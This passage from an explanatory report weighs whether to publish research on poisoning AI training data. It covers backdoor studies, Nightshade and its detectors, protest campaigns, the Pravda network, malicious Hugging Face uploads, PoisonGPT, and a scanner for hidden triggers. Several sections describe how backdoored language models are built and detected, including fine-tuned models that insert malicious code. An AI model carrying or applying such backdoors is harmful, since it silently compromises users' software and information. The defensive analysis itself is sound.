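This estimate counts each comment as one poisoned document from the 2025 study, but the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and the study's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough. Some developers also have a model paraphrase web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims about companies.

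### What the researchers released and withheld

Souly and colleagues published the results in full but withheld the code and data. Withholding them probably did little to hinder attackers, because Anthropic's post includes the trigger and the simple method the researchers used to build the poisoned documents. The expensive part was training 72 models, which an attacker doesn't need to do because the victim pays for the training.

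Souly and colleagues mention no advance warning to other developers in their ethics statement, and Anthropic mentions none in its post. It is unclear how long the three institutions kept the result private. The researchers could have told OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service they had used, but they had not found a fault particular to that service. A general warning would have had to go to everyone who trains a model on web text. People already running such models would have had nothing specific to look for, because the study showed that poisoning was possible but did not identify a poisoned model outside the laboratory.

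As with CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, nobody was preparing a patch that could have ended an embargo.

### The reasons for publishing

Souly and colleagues acknowledged that the paper might encourage attackers, but thought the risk acceptable because they had not demonstrated a complete attack, other researchers had already published the attacks they used, and they were not releasing code. They also argued that defenders have the advantage of moving second, since the developer can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. Defenders are more likely to inspect them if they know that an attack is practical.

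Anthropic added that the attacker's main difficulty was getting any document into the training data, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included "could always simply make the webpage bigger". Anthropic therefore expected the result to help defenders more than attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to test these arguments. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, when both sides of the debate borrowed ideas from software security. They argue that publishing a software vulnerability usually helps defenders because a vendor can write a patch in weeks and distribute it easily, and because attackers may well find the same bug themselves. They ask whether these conditions hold in other fields. The main questions about attackers are whether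 they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The answer also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can be distributed.

#### What attackers gain

Few attackers could have trained 72 language models to learn that 250 documents were enough. A government might have, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. This one probably matters most to people who could not have discovered the 250-document figure themselves but can apply it, and almost anyone can understand it.

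Anthropic's claim that the number of poisoned documents hardly matters looks weaker after Graf and colleagues' work. Suppose an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training text, or about 155,000 documents. With a 0.13% chance of success per page, the attacker would have to try about 120 million pages, compared with 190,000 for 250 documents. Access is still difficult in both cases, but the difficulty depends on how many documents the attack needs. An attacker could replace many small pages with a bigger one only if they controlled a page and knew that developers would collect it, and comment spam doesn't provide that control or knowledge.

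An attacker would still need to make the poison survive post-training and have an effect that justifies the effort. The 2025 paper didn't show how to do either, which is the best reason to think it gave attackers limited help.

#### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to make a discovery themselves, and Anthropic helped to make this one. Publication therefore most helped smaller developers, dataset maintainers and academics, who could not have afforded the experiments. It also corrected the belief that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. A developer who believed this might have expected the danger to shrink as its datasets grew, and might have looked only for large amounts of suspicious text.

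Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document, and that poison written in ordinary prose gives it little to detect. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them, which works whatever the trigger is. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Website owners could also require people to log in before commenting. These measures would reduce the risk, but each developer or site owner has to adopt them separately, and most don't protect existing models.

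Moving second helps a developer preparing its next training run. It helps less after a run has finished, because a backdoor discovered then may mean retraining. Attackers can also respond to new defences. Developers of open datasets often publish their filters, so an attacker can test new poison against them before posting it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with Grover, a model that generates fake news. When its developers removed the articles their detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

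#### The case for withholding

Locks are a closer comparison than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Developers who train on web text, like the locksmiths' customers, learned of a weakness they could remove completely only by giving up something they valued.

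Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. But they mainly had in mind misuse that exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. Their conclusion applies only partly to poisoning, which exploits a technical process that developers control, because developers can change how they collect text more easily than society can stop trusting voices.

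Publishing the 2025 result was probably right. The experiments fell well short of a usable attack, they corrected a false belief that could mislead defenders, and waiting would not have produced a patch. But much of this case depends on what the paper lacked, and later papers have supplied some of it. Hu and colleagues showed a harmful backdoor surviving post-training, Graf and colleagues described a way into the data, and both groups made their code public.

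Each of these papers adds only a little to what was already known, and each also proposes defences. Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept a small addition as an excuse. They think researchers should disregard similar work that exists or will soon appear, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, "the attacks we perform already exist in the literature" is a weak justification, because researchers could say the same about every later paper.

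### What conferences require

Security conferences generally expect authors who find a vulnerability to tell the vendor. That is little help when there is no vendor, so the conferences' broader ethics rules are more relevant. USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, required every paper for its August 2026 meeting to include an appendix on ethics, and could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate. Authors had to analyse how the work affects different groups of people, or justify another approach, and confirm that their plans for after publication were ethical too. Under USENIX's 2025 guidelines, authors had to consider ethics thoroughly but did not have to follow the guidelines to the letter.

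Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, the same conference immediately rejects papers whose authors do not share their research artefacts (datasets, scripts, programs and source code) publicly and permanently. The 2026 call is less strict and lets authors withhold artefacts to keep attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed", provided that they explain why in a separate appendix.

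That exception suits a software bug, because researchers can release their code once the vendor has distributed the patch. For pretraining poison, it could justify withholding code indefinitely, since some developers will always lack adequate defences. It could also justify almost no withholding, if reviewers decide that a partial filter counts as a defence. Poisoning researchers would have to argue the point case by case.

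The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Carlini and colleagues published the dataset study, has included a research ethics committee in its call for papers since 2022. The symposium has encouraged authors to consult the Menlo Report, a now-archived 2012 guide to ethics in computer-security research. One of the controversies that drew attention to research ethics was a case close to poisoning, in which University of Minnesota researchers deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux project without its consent. Graf and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by simulating their comments.

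Ethics review at a conference often comes too late to control a disclosure. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and announce vulnerabilities while the paper is under review, so the finding may already be public by the time reviewers reject the paper.

### Releasing some of the work

Authors can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe list what can be released separately: the basic result, the detailed method, the code, the datasets, the trained models and easy-to-use tools. Code mainly helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, while trained models mainly help people who can't pay for the computing. Authors can also put extra work into defensive tools and release those first, or share some material only with other researchers. For a time, Grover's developers gave the larger version only to researchers who wrote to them.

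Restrictions of this kind don't always last. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back the larger models, partly to show that the delay was futile. Copying a poisoning method can be even easier, because the attacker only has to write the documents.

A poisoned model may be safer to share than the code that generates the poison. An attacker wants to corrupt someone else's model and gains little from a laboratory model that produces gibberish. The study's 72 models, with a known trigger and known doses, would be valuable to a developer testing a backdoor detector. Souly and colleagues could have offered them to other researchers under an agreement while keeping the document generator private. This would work less well for Hu and colleagues' agents, since somebody could pass one off as a legitimate download.

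Researchers can also describe an attack without giving the exact text that triggers it. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) does this for 41 patterns of weakness in how language models handle their input, none of which involve poisoned training data. It includes abstracted versions of the prompts and the scoring rules, so readers can follow the reasoning and see what counted as a failure, though they have to do some work to repeat the tests.

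Researchers who withhold a file can still publish a cryptographic commitment to it. The simplest is a hash, like those LAION computed for its images. Nobody can recover the file from the hash, but if the researchers later release the file, anyone can check that it matches. For something as short as a trigger phrase, they should add random text before computing the hash, or others could find the phrase by trying likely ones. A commitment discourages researchers from changing their evidence afterwards and lets them prove that they had it when they published the hash. It does not prove that the attack works, and a developer who wants to test a filter still needs the file.

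## Poisoning tools released to the public, and campaigns found by outsiders

Souly and colleagues published their findings because they expected this to help defenders. Other people share poisoning techniques to put pressure on developers, and do not want developers to find an easy fix. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes one such tool, built at the University of Chicago, that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them malfunction.

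### What Nightshade does to a picture

An image generator learns what a word means from captioned pictures. Its training set may contain hundreds of millions of them, but relatively few illustrate any one word. Shan and colleagues found that in LAION-Aesthetic, a 600-million-picture subset of LAION-5B, over 92% of nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures (0.04% of the total). So someone who wants a model to draw dogs wrongly has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things.

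The crude way to poison an image generator is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This worked with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but a filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89% of them. Nightshade starts with a real, correctly captioned picture of a dog and changes its pixels slightly. People still see a dog, but the model's internal representation of the picture is close to that of a cat. Once the model has trained on enough of these pictures, anyone who asks it for a dog gets a cat, without using a secret trigger.

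Shan and colleagues tested the method on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and further trained three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pictures, as companies often do to update a model. They attacked 121 words for objects and art styles. About 100 altered pictures were usually enough to corrupt a word, and 200 succeeded more than 84% of the time. The damage also spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" drew puppies and huskies badly.

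When the researchers attacked 250 words at once, using 100 poisoned pictures for each word (25,000 in total), Stable Diffusion XL got worse at everything. If they used the same 100,000 clean pictures as in their other tests, a fifth of the new training data was poisoned.

A large model trained from scratch would be harder to corrupt. In the experiment that trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the word, at about 2% of them. The existing generators had learned each word from an average of 986,000 related pictures, so at that rate an attack would need nearly 20,000 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned samples, probably because hardly any clean data contradicts a rare trigger, whereas Nightshade has to counteract what the model learns from every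 clean picture of a dog.

### Why the researchers released it

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by using opt-out lists or robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Developers can ignore both, and outsiders have no reliable way to check. Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade gives developers a reason to comply, because a developer who has trained on poisoned pictures can do little except go back to an older version of the model. They hoped this would push developers towards licensing the pictures they use. They also argued that even a perfect detector would serve artists if developers used it to exclude pictures altered with Nightshade.

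Nightshade's developers released it as a standalone app for Windows and Mac, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. They say they told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing the paper. But they report the downloads in the same passage, so they may have told the companies only after releasing the app. It is unclear how any of the four responded.

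This notice differed from the one Carlini and colleagues sent to dataset maintainers because its senders had no patch to offer and did not want one. They even chose captions partly at random so that defenders could not repeat the process and recover the same poison. They did give developers some useful information by trying to defeat their own tool, using 300 poisoned pictures per word and several checks that a developer might run. These included three filters, each of which also flagged about 10% of harmless pictures.

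| Check | Poisoned pictures found | Reduction in the attack's success |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pictures with unusually high training error | 47% | Under 5% |
| Discard pictures that match their captions poorly | 47% | Under 4% |
| Discard pictures that pull the weights in unusual directions | Under 32% | Not reported |
| Replace every caption with a machine-written one | Does not look for them | Under 6% |

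A filter that finds 47% leaves 159 of the 300 pictures in place, which is still more than the attack needs.

Shan and colleagues list only the four companies as having been notified. They name NovelAI, Scenario.gg and Lensa AI among the businesses that continue training public models on new pictures, and three of their four tests imitate this practice. They also thought that smaller companies had no incentive to respect opt-outs. The developers with the most reason to worry about Nightshade may therefore have learned of it from the press.

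### Countermeasures, and whether the toolmakers heard first

In 2025 researchers from the Technical University of Darmstadt, the University of Cambridge and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented a much better detector, LightShed. They reported that it found 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. To build it, they used the public protection tools to make as many poisoned examples as they needed, then extracted the pattern the examples had in common. AI developers can generate examples in the same way from any poisoning tool released to artists.

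LightShed also removes the alteration, which is worse for artists than detection alone because a developer can then train on the cleaned picture instead of leaving it out.

For artists, this was a security flaw in software they relied on, and the University of Chicago researchers were the vendor. According to the LightShed project page, Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total. Glaze is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy one artist's style. Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten* quotes the LightShed researchers as saying they followed "strict responsible disclosure protocols", but this does not establish whom they told or how long they waited. According to the University of Cambridge, the researchers hoped publicity would alert artists to the weakness. They share the code only on request and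 for research, although a well-funded developer could probably rebuild it from the paper.

An earlier attack on Glaze is better documented. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the Glaze team thanks the six researchers behind the attack for providing their code and discussing it before publication. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure to the makers of a protective tool.

Advance notice may not help much, however. The Glaze team promised greater robustness in version 2.0, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that the update protected no better against the copying methods tested in the paper. The researchers had already finished their user study when version 2.0 came out, so this result rests on a smaller set of experiments, with drawings by one artist who had given permission. Even a successful update can't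 protect pictures that someone has already downloaded.

### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Artists use Nightshade on their own pictures, but some campaigns reported in 2026 have a broader target, the AI industry's supply of text. Poison Fountain, launched in January, tries to get companies' web crawlers to collect corrupted training data. Futurism reports that a source told The Register the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they could report weaknesses to their employers and have chosen sabotage instead, but the claim comes from the project's own side.

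*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated add-on for the forum software Discourse, makes it easier to join in by fetching the corrupted material and serving it from a forum's pages. By default it lists those pages in robots.txt, so crawlers that obey the file don't collect them.

It is unclear whether Poison Fountain has damaged any model. Futurism said it could "in theory" do so at a large enough scale. The 250-document result is little evidence that the project can work, because it concerned a backdoor. Halder and colleagues found that general damage instead depends on the poisoned share of the training data, so the project would need far more than 250 pages.

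The evidence of an effect is better for r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims as if they were fact. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the forum began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. In June, members invented a story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died, Trump of rabies after Vance bit him. The search engine DuckDuckGo then repeated both deaths as fact in its AI-written summaries. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* credits Futurism with the first report. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further updates.

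The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) classes the episode as data poisoning, in a summary marked as AI-generated. DuckDuckGo's AI probably found the false story while looking things up to answer, rather than learning it through poisoned model weights. The invented death was dated 7 June and the OECD's entry is from 25 June, which leaves little time to train and release a model. The AI's answer also cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, as a system does when it looks things up.

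The same confusion surrounds an experiment that the security writer Bruce Schneier recounts in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best tech reporter at eating hot dogs, and within a day Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. Developers do not retrain their models overnight, so the app almost certainly found the page in a search.

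Reddit has taken no action against the forum. A spokesperson told AdNews that the forum's content is "clearly satire" and so would not generally count as misleading. That test is sensible for human readers, but the members are writing for software that can't reliably detect satire and repeats the claim to people who never see the forum.

### Self-defence and harm to bystanders

The argument for poisoning as self-defence is that it harms only those who choose to expose themselves by taking material without permission. A company can avoid Nightshade by asking artists for a licence, and under the Discourse add-on's default setting, a crawler can avoid the poisoned pages by obeying robots.txt. Artists also have few other ways to enforce a refusal.

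Poisoning aimed at a company can also harm other people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". Customers who had no part in collecting the data receive the bad answers, and a dataset maintainer can pass poisoned pictures to a university laboratory as easily as to a company. The Catalan newspaper Segre's *Envenenar la IA* reports a legal debate over whether preventive sabotage is legitimate, and whether the saboteurs are liable if an altered model injures a third party. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, says that manipulating these systems is fairly easy but doubts that it amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

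How much this matters depends on what the poisoned model gets wrong. Someone who asks for a picture of a car and gets a cow will notice and lose only a few seconds. Corrupted code or medical text can mislead a reader who has no reason to doubt it. Nightshade has the strongest claim to be self-defence, because artists apply it to their own work and the errors it causes are visible. The rabies story has a much weaker claim, because it protected nobody's writing and misled people who had only typed a question into a search engine.

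Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that these groups do much the same thing as companies that tailor web pages so that chatbots will mention their brands. The comparison suggests that developers would have to deal with planted text even if they persuaded protesters to stop. Public campaigns unintentionally give developers some warning, since a developer can read r/poisonai and exclude it from training data.

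### The Pravda network

The operators of the Pravda network have not announced their campaign, so outsiders had to discover it and infer its purpose. The network, also known as Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them. The technology news site The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites.

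In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, reported that the network was probably aimed at AI systems more than at human readers. It named the technique "LLM grooming", the mass publication of text in the hope that language models will absorb it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers cautiously described a "potential intent" to make chatbots reproduce propaganda. The network's low readership fits that explanation, but would also fit a propaganda operation that is bad at attracting readers.

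NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet in exile.

This number is worrying, but NewsGuard chose stories that the network had promoted, so the test does not measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary use. The test also can't show where a chatbot got a story. The network produces no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so a chatbot may have got the same claim from the state broadcaster that first made it.

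The test is even worse at showing whether a chatbot got a claim from training or from live search. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests search, but the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the same findings as evidence that the articles enter the training data. The Ukrainian outlet 112.ua reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles. A citation is good evidence that a chatbot found the page in a search, but the model could also have learned the claim in training.

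One way to separate the two would be to ask the same models the same questions with web search switched off. Outsiders can do this for some products, but they usually can't inspect the training data. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* argues that they can detect grooming only from a chatbot's answers because AI companies reveal so little about their sources. A developer could learn far more than NewsGuard by searching its own training text for the network's domains. NewsGuard's figures show that chatbots repeat these stories, but not that the network has altered any model's weights.

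An operator can remove 150 websites from a chatbot's search results almost immediately, but cleaning the training data helps only the next model. It is unclear whether the companies behind the ten chatbots did either.

Axios published NewsGuard's findings as an exclusive on 6 March 2025, and it is also unclear whether the companies had heard them before the press did. A long embargo would have been hard to justify, because the operators already knew what they were publishing, and people who asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine needed the warning as much as the developers did. The one drawback of publication was that it showed the operators how much investigators knew. They could then move the same articles to new domains, and a developer who had only blocked the old domains would have to find the articles again.

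## Poisoned models on public hubs: who tells those who downloaded them

An attacker can upload an altered model directly to a hub, without waiting for a developer to collect planted text. People who discover such a model usually report it to the hub, which can remove it. Removal does not affect copies already downloaded, and it is much less clear who is responsible for warning the people who have them.

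### Malicious code and poisoned weights

An attacker can tamper with a model's weights or with the code that comes with them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats these as separate threats, although news reports tend to call both "malicious models".

Malicious code in a model is ordinary malware. It runs on the user's computer, where it can steal passwords or let a stranger take control. The common pickle file format makes this easy because a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out as soon as someone loads the file. Scanners can search a file for such instructions. According to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

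Poisoned weights cause harm through the model's answers. The file contains only numbers, as it should, and nobody knows what a harmful set of numbers looks like. Trend Micro considers static analysis, which inspects software without running it, poorly suited to finding backdoors in models. JFrog's count therefore doesn't show how many models have poisoned weights. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*, published by the security company Semgrep in July 2026, says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

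### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. Somebody copied its description almost word for word into a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added instructions to run a script. The attack depended on this script rather than on the model's weights. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials.

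HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the AI security company identified a malicious script in the repository on 7 May. The repository had reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated.

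HiddenLayer told Hugging Face and published its advisory on the same day. The first version of the advisory mentions the report to Hugging Face but no removal, while the version updated on 8 May says that Hugging Face had taken the repository down. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits 1* (2026) also reports that Hugging Face disabled access. The public warning therefore seems to have come out while the files were still available. This was sensible, because there was no patch to wait for, users could protect themselves by not running the script, and an embargo would have led to more victims.

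The advisory also told anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. HiddenLayer listed the hashes of the malicious files and the internet addresses they contacted, so that companies could search their own records for victims. It also named six repositories under another account, each with a nearly identical script. These had been uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks before the advisory, under names that made them look like versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

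*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the independent researcher halaali198, gives a longer timeline for a similar case. The file was uploaded on 27 March 2026, and the researcher reported it on 30 March. Hugging Face later removed it, but the timeline does not say when. The researcher also reported the case to Amazon, because the malware connected to a server rented from Amazon's cloud service. Closing that server could make the malware harmless even on computers that had already downloaded it. Poisoned weights need no connection to the attacker, so nobody can disable them remotely this way.

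Scanners miss some malicious code too. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes two models that got past Picklescan, the hub's scanner for pickle files, because their creators had used unusual compression and deliberately damaged the files. The security company ReversingLabs reported them, and Hugging Face removed both and improved the scanner. halaali198 reported another model on 5 May 2026 in *Malicious ML Model Report*, having found its malicious behaviour by loading the file under observation. Such reports can protect even people who never hear about them, because the hub can update its scanner to detect the same trick in other files.

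### PoisonGPT and the warning Hugging Face did not get

In the best-known demonstration of poisoned weights on a hub, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave one false answer and otherwise performed as before. When asked who first landed on the moon, the model named Yuri Gagarin. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change, which is unsurprising because only a question about the altered fact would have exposed it.

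Huynh and Hardouin worked at Mithril Security, a company that wanted people to be able to verify where a model came from. They uploaded the altered model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Someone who copied the model's name into a program might not have seen the warning.

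Mithril had exchanged messages with Hugging Face before uploading the model but didn't mention the plan. Huynh said this was because the example was educational and would have little impact, since the model was weak and differed from the original by one fact. According to the AI Incident Database, he later conceded that more coordination "could have been useful to properly market our findings". That reason concerns publicity, but advance notice would also have let Hugging Face decide whether to host the experiment and prepare a message for anyone who downloaded the model.

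Mithril's secrecy served a purpose, since an announced test would have shown less about whether a hub notices poisoned models. But Mithril also offered strangers a working copy of the altered model, whereas Carlini and colleagues had made sure that their study sent nobody poisoned data. The harm was probably slight, because few people would rely on a weak model for the history of space travel.

A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that AI models need closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. A format that stores only weights keeps out malicious code, but it would not keep out PoisonGPT, because the poisoning is in the weights themselves. The *PoisonGPT* entry in PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of AI attacks, lists no CVE number for the case.

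### A backdoor for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, described on social media an experiment that showed how easy it is to make a more dangerous alteration. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to use different JavaScript coding conventions, even when instructed not to. That worked easily, so she went on to what she called "a proper backdoor", as quoted in Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*.

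According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make an open-weight model reliably write code that would let an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were also easier to compromise in the experiment, as Hu and colleagues found with backdoors planted during pretraining.

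A report on social media is weaker evidence than a paper with documented methods and repeated runs, but the basic claim is believable because somebody who controls the whole fine-tuning process can add as many poisoned examples as they like. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models using a small add-on to the weights. The models behaved normally on the other tasks tested, but inserted malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

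The ten-example figure matters most when the attacker does not control training and can only slip material into somebody else's fine-tuning dataset, because ten examples are much easier to hide there than a thousand. It provides little evidence about poisoning during pretraining.

Because anyone can download and fine-tune the weights, neither demonstration revealed a bug that the original developer could fix, and the useful warning was for users. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* quotes Paxton-Fear as asking whether people can trust fine-tuned models that others post online and advertise as a way to save money. She thought users would need more than performance tests and a promise that the model won't write insecure code.

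### What happens to the copies

Hugging Face removes reported files and, in the ReversingLabs case, also improved its scanner. It is unclear whether Hugging Face also contacts people who downloaded a file before its removal. HiddenLayer wrote its advisory for "users who may have downloaded it before the takedown" and does not mention Hugging Face contacting them.

In theguptalog's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* (2026), a blogger claims to have uploaded a dataset with 1,000 rows of clean code and 50 that contained a backdoor. The blogger says that people downloaded it 2,400 times between October 2025 and March 2026, and that Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of being told in April but warned none of the downloaders. The story is weak evidence about the hub's usual practice, because nobody else has confirmed it and the picture of the dataset's page is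 an AI-generated mock-up. If the story is true, the blogger also exposed other people's models to a real backdoor for half a year.

Hugging Face does warn its users when its own systems are breached. After one breach, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised people to replace their access tokens (a kind of password for programs), check their accounts for unusual activity, and write to its security address if they thought they were affected. A similar notice about a removed model would reach only those downloaders who happened to read it.

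Notifying people individually requires knowing who they are. A download counter doesn't identify them, and HiddenLayer's case shows how easily somebody can inflate the count. Hubs could ask for contact details before a download, as LAION has, though this would make downloading somewhat less private and convenient. Leaving a message at the model's old address is simpler, and Hugging Face did this for a copy of LAION's withdrawn dataset, but only people who return to that address will see it. A program that downloads the model each time it runs will stop working after the removal, which at least alerts its owner, while one that uses a saved copy will keep working.

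Makers of derived models are even harder to reach. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Somebody may have fine-tuned the poisoned model, combined it with another, or compressed it to run on a laptop, and then posted the result under a new name. The hub would have to find and test each version. The makers would then have to warn their own users, some of whom may have made further versions.

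People warned about poisoned weights also have more to do than people warned about malware. Someone who used a model like Paxton-Fear's to write software can delete the model in a minute, but the insecure code it wrote will stay in the software until somebody reviews it. Few people record which model wrote which lines.

### What a signature proves

Mithril's remedy for PoisonGPT was to let people check where a model came from, which is usually done with signatures. The publisher computes a hash of the model's files and signs it with a private key, a secret number only the publisher has. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the files have not changed since somebody with the private key signed them.

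The check would have exposed both impostors described above if users had required the real publisher's key. Open-OSS could not have produced OpenAI's signature, and EleuterAI could not have produced EleutherAI's. But either could have signed its files with its own key, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted them. Trend Micro proposes that hubs build signing into their platforms, so users wouldn't have to find each publisher's key themselves.

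A signature doesn't show how a model behaves or what data it was trained on. Alder, the fictional company whose training data somebody had poisoned, would have signed its coding model in good faith, and every copy would have passed the signature check with the backdoor in place.

Semgrep argued that open weights are harder to trust than ordinary programs, because experts can take a program apart to work out everything it does but cannot do the same with weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so people who accept only the original release are safe from it. It adds that an audit is possible only with the weights, whereas a company offering a closed model online can change it without telling anyone.

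The reply is right about impostors, but it helps less with the models that worried Paxton-Fear, because someone who wants a fine-tuned version has deliberately chosen a new file and has no original to compare it with. For poison that was there before the signing, flyingpenguin recommends retraining the model from data whose origin others have verified, to see whether the result is the same. That would be a strong check, but the developer would have to publish the training data and someone would have to pay to train the model again.

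Hashes are also of limited use in recalls. If a hub published the hash of a poisoned model, people could check whether they had that exact file. Any fine-tuning changes the file and therefore the hash, so makers and users of derived models would find no match even if the backdoor had survived. They need a test that works on the weights themselves.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

Microsoft announced such a test in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that needs only the model's files, with no further training or advance knowledge of the trigger.

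The method relies on a side effect of poisoning: models tend to memorise the examples that gave them the backdoor. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker comes before each message from the user. If someone gives a model this marker and nothing else, it continues by inventing a user's message, and a poisoned model often reproduces one of the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then works in four steps:

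1. It prompts the model in this way 510 times, with different settings, to get a varied set of outputs.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate piece in front of a few ordinary questions, scores how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries these on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

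The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate text x, it is the average over the test questions of

γ × A(x) + δ × E(x) + ζ × D(x),

where a low total is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A measures attention, meaning how strongly the words of the question draw on the candidate text when the model processes them. It is low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. E measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and a trigger that always produces the same reply makes it very predictable. (E also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.) D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

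Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time.

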